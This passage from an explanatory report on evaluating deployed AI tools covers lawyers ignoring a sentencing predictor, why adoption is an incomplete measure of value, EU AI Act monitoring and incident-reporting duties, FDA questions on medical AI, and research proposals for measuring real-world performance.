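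Suppose a tool's predictions are always off by five months. A lawyer is exactly right in six cases out of ten and off by 15 months in the other four, for an average error of six months. The tool has the lower average error, but the lawyer makes more near-perfect predictions. If a five-month error would rarely change a client's decision and a 15-month error often would, average error is the better measure here. If the client is weighing two offers three months apart, the lawyer's six exact predictions may be worth more.

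Algorithm aversion in the original sense, where people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, probably explains only part of what happened in the trial. Lawyers who hardly used the tool cannot have seen many of its errors. An obvious mistake might explain why a lawyer gave up after trying it twice, but not why a lawyer would never log in.

### Whether the lawyers were wrong

The lawyers may have had good reason to ignore the tool, even though it predicted better than they did on average. By noticing an obvious error, a lawyer may discover a small group of cases where the tool does much worse than its average.

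In a hypothetical office with 100 cases, ten clients have agreed to testify against someone else, which usually shortens a sentence. The lawyer knows about these agreements, but they are not among the tool's inputs.

| Who makes the estimate | Average error in 90 ordinary cases | Average error in 10 unusual cases | Average error overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lawyer | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
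| The tool | 6 months | 30 months | 8.4 months |
| The tool, except that the lawyer takes over in unusual cases | 6 months | 10 months | 6.4 months |

The lawyer who ignores the tool does worst. A lawyer who notices that it overlooked a client's cooperation can apply that knowledge to nine other cases and do better than the tool. But a lawyer who overrules the tool too often loses this advantage. In this example, once they also overrule it in 50 ordinary cases, they do no better than if they had always followed it.

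The main question is therefore whether people can pick the right cases to overrule, and the evidence is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, which suggests they could spot at least some of its errors. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people overruled highly reliable predictions.

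The quiz is also inconclusive. It would favour the algorithm, because lawyers predicting a sentence from a written summary lack whatever they would have learned from the client or the prosecutor. Test conditions can change whether people or algorithms predict better. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which untrained people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. It found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better under others.

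The lawyers' complaint about missing information seems to justify overruling some predictions, but not refusing to look at any. Their doubts about the benefit are harder to dismiss, because if a prediction would rarely change their advice, even a few minutes of logging in might have been better spent on the case. The trial had no results yet to show otherwise.

### Adoption as a multiplier

A tool's total benefit depends on both how much people use it and how much good each use does:

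Realised benefit = N × a × b

where N is the number of cases in which people could use the tool, a is the share in which they do, and b is the average benefit per use, after subtracting any harm. If a is zero, so is the benefit, so adoption belongs among the measures of a deployed system. But if b is negative, higher adoption does more harm.

Suppose the invented office grows to 1,000 cases, 900 ordinary and 100 unusual. In an ordinary case, using the tool shortens the sentence by one month on average. In an unusual case, a lawyer who follows its prediction gives bad advice, and the client serves an extra 12 months.

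| How lawyers use the tool | Adoption (a) | Months saved per use (b) | Total months saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 20 ordinary cases | 2% | 1 | 20 |
| In half of the ordinary cases | 45% | 1 | 450 |
| In every case, because the office requires it | 100% | −0.3 | −300 |
| In every ordinary case, after the office adds a check that excludes unusual ones | 90% | 1 | 900 |

An office that judged the tool by adoption would choose the third row, the only one in which clients serve more time in total. The formula is still correct there, but b has changed along with a. People who choose when to use a tool may avoid the cases where it fails, and requiring them to use it everywhere removes that protection.

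Real tools can also have users but no measurable benefit. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges who had begun to receive algorithmic predictions of defendants' risk. The judges changed their sentencing in response, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, apparently because they also had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

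### Looking for errors before promoting use

When a tool with good test results goes unused, managers should find out whether the people avoiding it have noticed a fault. They should do this before they order more training, send reminders or make the tool compulsory, because if there is a fault, wider use will multiply the harm. Making the tool compulsory would also make the usage figures uninformative.

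Usage records can help to narrow down the cause:

| Pattern | Possible cause | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most people never open the tool | It is inconvenient, or they expect no benefit | Whether use rises when the prediction appears in the case file |
| People try it a few times and stop | They saw errors, or learned nothing new | The predictions they saw, compared with the eventual sentences |
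| People use it for some kinds of case only | They may know where it fails | Its accuracy for each kind of case separately |

The office also needs to interview its lawyers, since two people can abandon a tool for different reasons. The most useful questions are about a particular case, such as which prediction looked wrong and what information the lawyer had that the tool lacked. The office can then search its closed cases for others with the same feature and measure the tool's error on them. If the lawyers were right, it can add the missing information or withhold predictions in such cases, and if not, it can show them the evidence. Clinicians' reasons for rejecting AI drafts are valuable in the same way.

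When the search finds nothing seriously wrong, a campaign or a more convenient design makes sense. Low use is weak evidence of a bad tool, because organisations can prevent people from using a good one. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines a risk assessment tool that Pennsylvania developed for judges over about a decade, after a 2010 law required one. The state's sentencing commission found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. The study attributes the tool's non-use to differences between counties in the reports prepared before sentencing, changes the commission made in response to years of resistance, and problems in getting information to judges. General distrust of algorithms does not explain it, because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

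The Pennsylvania case also shows that a legal mandate can get a tool built without getting anyone to use it. Duke Fuqua's *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work* describes a related problem with a hospital tool that predicted which patients would be readmitted. The researchers found that pressure from health regulators may get such tools into use, but long-term adoption often falters, especially when staff cannot easily see the tool's value.

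Public defenders have the same difficulty, because a client receives only one sentence and nobody sees what would have happened with different advice. Every few months, an office could send each lawyer a short list of their own closed cases, with the tool's prediction, the estimate the lawyer had written down beforehand and the actual sentence. This would give lawyers some of the missing feedback by showing them the cases where the tool did better than they did, as well as its obvious mistakes.

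## What laws and research proposals ask deployers to measure

Most of the organisations in the earlier sections chose what to measure, but the European Union's AI Act will soon require some companies to monitor certain AI systems after release and report serious harm. The American medical regulator has asked how people measure AI devices in real use, and several groups of researchers have proposed voluntary measures.

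### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The Act's duties to monitor systems and report incidents under Articles 72 and 73 apply to "high-risk" AI. This mostly means AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Most AI falls outside this group. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made while officials were drafting the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

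The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, such as an employer using a hiring tool, must monitor how the system operates and pass relevant information to the provider.

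A provider that recorded only user satisfaction would probably break these rules, because they require an appropriate level of accuracy. But the Act does not specify which figures to collect or how many errors are too many. Providers choose their own thresholds in advance and must test their systems against them.

The European Commission proposed dropping the idea of a standard monitoring plan, saying this would give businesses more flexibility. The final amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead require the Commission to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. If the template covers only complaints and breakdowns, many companies will probably report little else, whereas a section on undetected errors would require them to look for those too.

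### Which incidents count as serious

Article 73 requires providers to report an incident if the system led, directly or indirectly, to one of several kinds of harm. The time limits come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, and the examples are invented:

| Consequence | Example | Latest time for a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone dies | A system ranks a heart attack as non-urgent and the ambulance comes too late | 10 days |
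| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | The same mistake leaves the patient disabled | 15 days |
| A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A control system wrecks a city's water pumps | 2 days |

The two-day limit also applies to breaches of EU law that harm people in several countries. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

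Because indirect harm counts, a provider can't avoid reporting it on the grounds that a human dispatcher made the final decision. This matters for most of the systems covered here, which do harm only when somebody acts on their output.

The time limits for reporting an incident run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. If nobody realises that a hiring tool has rejected people unlawfully, the time limit never starts. Incident reports therefore cover only the harm that people notice and connect to the system. Finding other harm requires active monitoring.

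Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate medical device rules already cover deaths and injuries. Counting all the harm from medical AI in Europe would therefore require combining the two sets of reports.

Authorities may also disagree about which incidents are serious. The 2024 paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies this as a main difficulty, particularly for high-risk systems. If one country counted a week in hospital as serious harm and another counted only permanent injury, the second would report fewer incidents from the same system. That would weaken what the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes as an early warning system for harmful patterns.

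### The dates after the 2026 changes

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 73 formally takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

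The first date, from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, has little practical effect. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Companies should therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a tool that makes mistakes.

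The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

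In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mostly delayed them. That may be right, but the delay also postpones the evidence that could settle the question, because nobody can compare the cost of the reports with the harm they uncover until companies start reporting.

### The FDA's questions about medical AI

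In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December 2025, on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. A device can become less accurate after approval because patients, equipment or clinical habits change, even if its software doesn't. The agency asked which performance measures people used, where their data came from, what would prompt them to investigate further, and how clinicians' use of a device affected its results.

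The request imposed no duties, but American manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. These reports are a poor way to find missed diagnoses. When a patient dies of sepsis after an alert failed to sound, staff may reasonably blame the infection and never think to report the software.

Mammography software shows why the FDA's questions matter. If approval had required clinics to record recalls, biopsies and later cancers from the start, evidence from ordinary practice could have been available years sooner.

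### Government targets for adoption

Some governments have set goals for the use of AI itself. Canada's new strategy aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026). The editorial says the numbers are meant to imply that productivity and employment gains will follow.

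An adoption target has some merit, because many firms may not have tried tools that would help them, and a government can count users every year without waiting for slow economic data. But all uses count equally, so an Ontario clinic whose AI scribe recorded the wrong drugs could count towards the target as much as one with an accurate scribe. Mammography software would have easily met such a target, regardless of how much it helped patients.

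A government could keep the target and also measure benefits. If it subsidised AI for small firms, it could choose recipients by lottery and, two years later, compare their output, wages and customer complaints with those of the applicants who missed out. The comparison would show whether raising adoption from 12% to 60% was worth the money, at least for firms like those that applied.

### What existing research measures

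Companies that want to go beyond adoption will find plenty of measures, but little help in connecting them to harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that tested AI systems against ethical principles. Nearly half concerned fairness, and most of the rest concerned transparency, privacy or trust. The researchers recorded which part of a system each measure examined. Some measures examined more than one:

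| Part of the system | Share of measures |
| --- | --- |
| The model | 57% |
| Its outputs | 43% |
| How users and outputs interact | 25% |
| The data | 16% |

They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users later experienced. One common measure, for example, counts how often a model completes a sentence with offensive language. This count shows that the model could hurt someone, but not how many people read such sentences or what happened to those readers.

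Only 27% of the measures came with a stated criterion for judging the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the limit. One exception is the rule of thumb in discrimination cases that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If a tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 76% and the tool fails. The shortage of such limits is a problem for the AI Act, which depends on providers choosing sensible ones. Providers could base limits on expected harm, like those for different GOV.UK Chat topics.

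The review covers papers published up to 2023, and the reviewers had to judge for themselves which harm each measure related to. But newer work has similar gaps. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) examined 84 papers on AI agents from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 83% measured technical performance, 30% measured human factors such as trust or ease of use, and only 5% followed a system over time.

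Rismani and colleagues classify acceptance rate as a measure of influence, so a high rate can be a warning that users rely on the system too much. GitHub treated a high rate as a sign that programmers found Copilot useful. Either reading can be correct, depending on the system's accuracy. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, someone who judged every suggestion perfectly would accept 70% of them, so a higher rate means that users accepted some incorrect suggestions. A deployer therefore learns much more from separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect suggestions than from a combined rate.

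### What the new proposals would record

Two recent proposals would measure how people interact with AI systems. Schwartz and Waters describe the first, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and explain how they used, adapted or abandoned the systems. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into regular indicators of how useful a system is, how much friction it causes and how well it handles problems.

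FRAME's organisers treat differences between users as something to measure. Two employees may word the same request differently, get different answers and check them with different care. An average score on a fixed set of prompts does not show these differences. Sponsors would support the trials so that each company need not build its own.

The weakness of FRAME's panels is that the results do not affect their members. In the film-trivia experiments, even small stakes made people more careful. FRAME plans to use safe substitutes for high-stakes tasks, which protects participants but may make them less careful than they would be with their own money or health. The panels would still be well suited to estimating how many errors users miss, because researchers can set tasks with known answers.

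Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make the second proposal in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. None of the 16 tests of AI behaviour they examined gave credit for helping users check an answer, for example by citing a source or stating how uncertain the answer was. Only one of the 11 tests in their main audit fully measured how the user and the system divide the work of repairing a misunderstanding.

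The researchers also gave three leading models the same instruction to help users check the output. One model's score for helping users do this rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its instructions will still work after its supplier switches models. The researchers recommend publishing a profile of the whole deployed system, with separate entries for different features, instead of one score for the model.

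The proposals would record different things, and each would miss something:

| Proposal | What it would record | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRAME | How people use, adapt or abandon a system on realistic tasks | Harm that appears later or affects people outside the panel |
| Profile of the deployed system | Whether the system helps users to check answers and repair misunderstandings | Whether users take that help |
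| Four categories, from Jafari Meimandi and colleagues | Technical performance, users' experience, change over time and fit with the workplace | How to weigh a gain in one category against a loss in another |

The gap in the second row could be large. GOV.UK Chat's links would presumably do well on such a profile, but they protect only users who open them. An evaluator could plant errors in some answers and compare how many users catch the errors with and without the links.

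### Whether usage data are enough

Companies can object that they already track their systems closely. Logs cover every user, cost little and can show within hours that people have stopped using a feature or started rejecting its answers. Volunteer panels cannot match their coverage, cost or speed, and surveys depend on people's memories.

Logs mostly record what the deployer wants to know, such as how many people came back, how long they waited and what each answer cost. A parent who asks about childcare payments wants to know whether the answer is right and how much money they could lose if it isn't, but the log usually ends when they close the app. Schwartz and Waters similarly say that existing tools can track inputs and outputs but don't easily capture how people change their behaviour. People who never use the system, such as job applicants it ranks, may not appear in usage data at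 all.

Usage data can answer users' questions if somebody links the data to outcomes. Schwartz and Waters give the example of smartphones, where large-scale data linking screen time to sleep and attention informed features such as "do not disturb". A tax authority could similarly check whether people who followed a chatbot's answer later had to pay penalties. It would need a fair comparison group and would have to connect private conversations to tax records.

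### Privacy and the burden on small deployers

Linking records this way could make people reluctant to ask honest questions. A deployer can reduce the risk by asking a random sample of users for consent, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It can also delete the link between a conversation and a person once it has recorded the outcome.

Checking whether a system treats groups equally requires especially sensitive data. For example, a hospital must know its patients' ethnicity to find out whether its AI scribe makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers to use such data to detect bias, but only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. Those that use it must restrict access and delete it afterwards. The amendments do not require deployers to use the data this way, so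 a deployer can choose not to run such checks.

Small organisations have too few cases to learn much alone. If a clinic spends ten minutes checking each of 50 AI-written notes, the work takes more than eight hours. Even if it finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. If 100 similar clinics did the same and none found a serious error, their combined 5,000 notes would lower that limit to 0.06%.

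This is a good argument for making providers responsible for monitoring, as the AI Act does, since they can combine data from all their customers. But a provider has an interest in finding few errors, so someone independent should recheck part of the sample. Poor results at one clinic could also go unnoticed in the combined figure, for example if many of its patients speak a dialect that the scribe transcribes poorly. Each clinic would therefore need a simple way to report problems and compare its results with the average.

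### When better reporting looks like more harm

A rise in reported incidents can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that staff have become better at reporting. Dividing by the number of uses corrects for growth in use, but not for changes in reporting. This is one reason compliance reports were a poor way to rank driverless-car companies.

An organisation can estimate the reporting rate by having reviewers look for incidents in a random sample of cases, without knowing which ones staff had reported. In this invented example, a hospital encourages its staff to report more problems in the second year:

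| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that staff reported | 30 | 45 |
| Incidents that reviewers found | 40 | 30 |
| Those that staff had also reported | 12 (30%) | 18 (60%) |
| Estimated total | 100 | 75 |

In the first year, staff reported 30% of the incidents that reviewers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 30 reports came from a total of 100. In the second year they reported 60%, so the same calculation gives a total of 75 incidents from 45 reports. The estimated number of incidents therefore fell by a quarter, even though reports rose by half.

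The estimate depends on reviewers being as likely to find an unreported incident as a reported one. But staff and reviewers will both tend to notice obvious errors and miss subtle ones, so the true totals are probably higher. Chance could also account for much of the apparent fall, because the numbers are so small.

A regulator that punished every increase in incident reports would encourage companies to report less. It could instead ask for the reviewers' results along with the incident count, and treat an unusually low count from a heavily used system as a reason to inspect that system.
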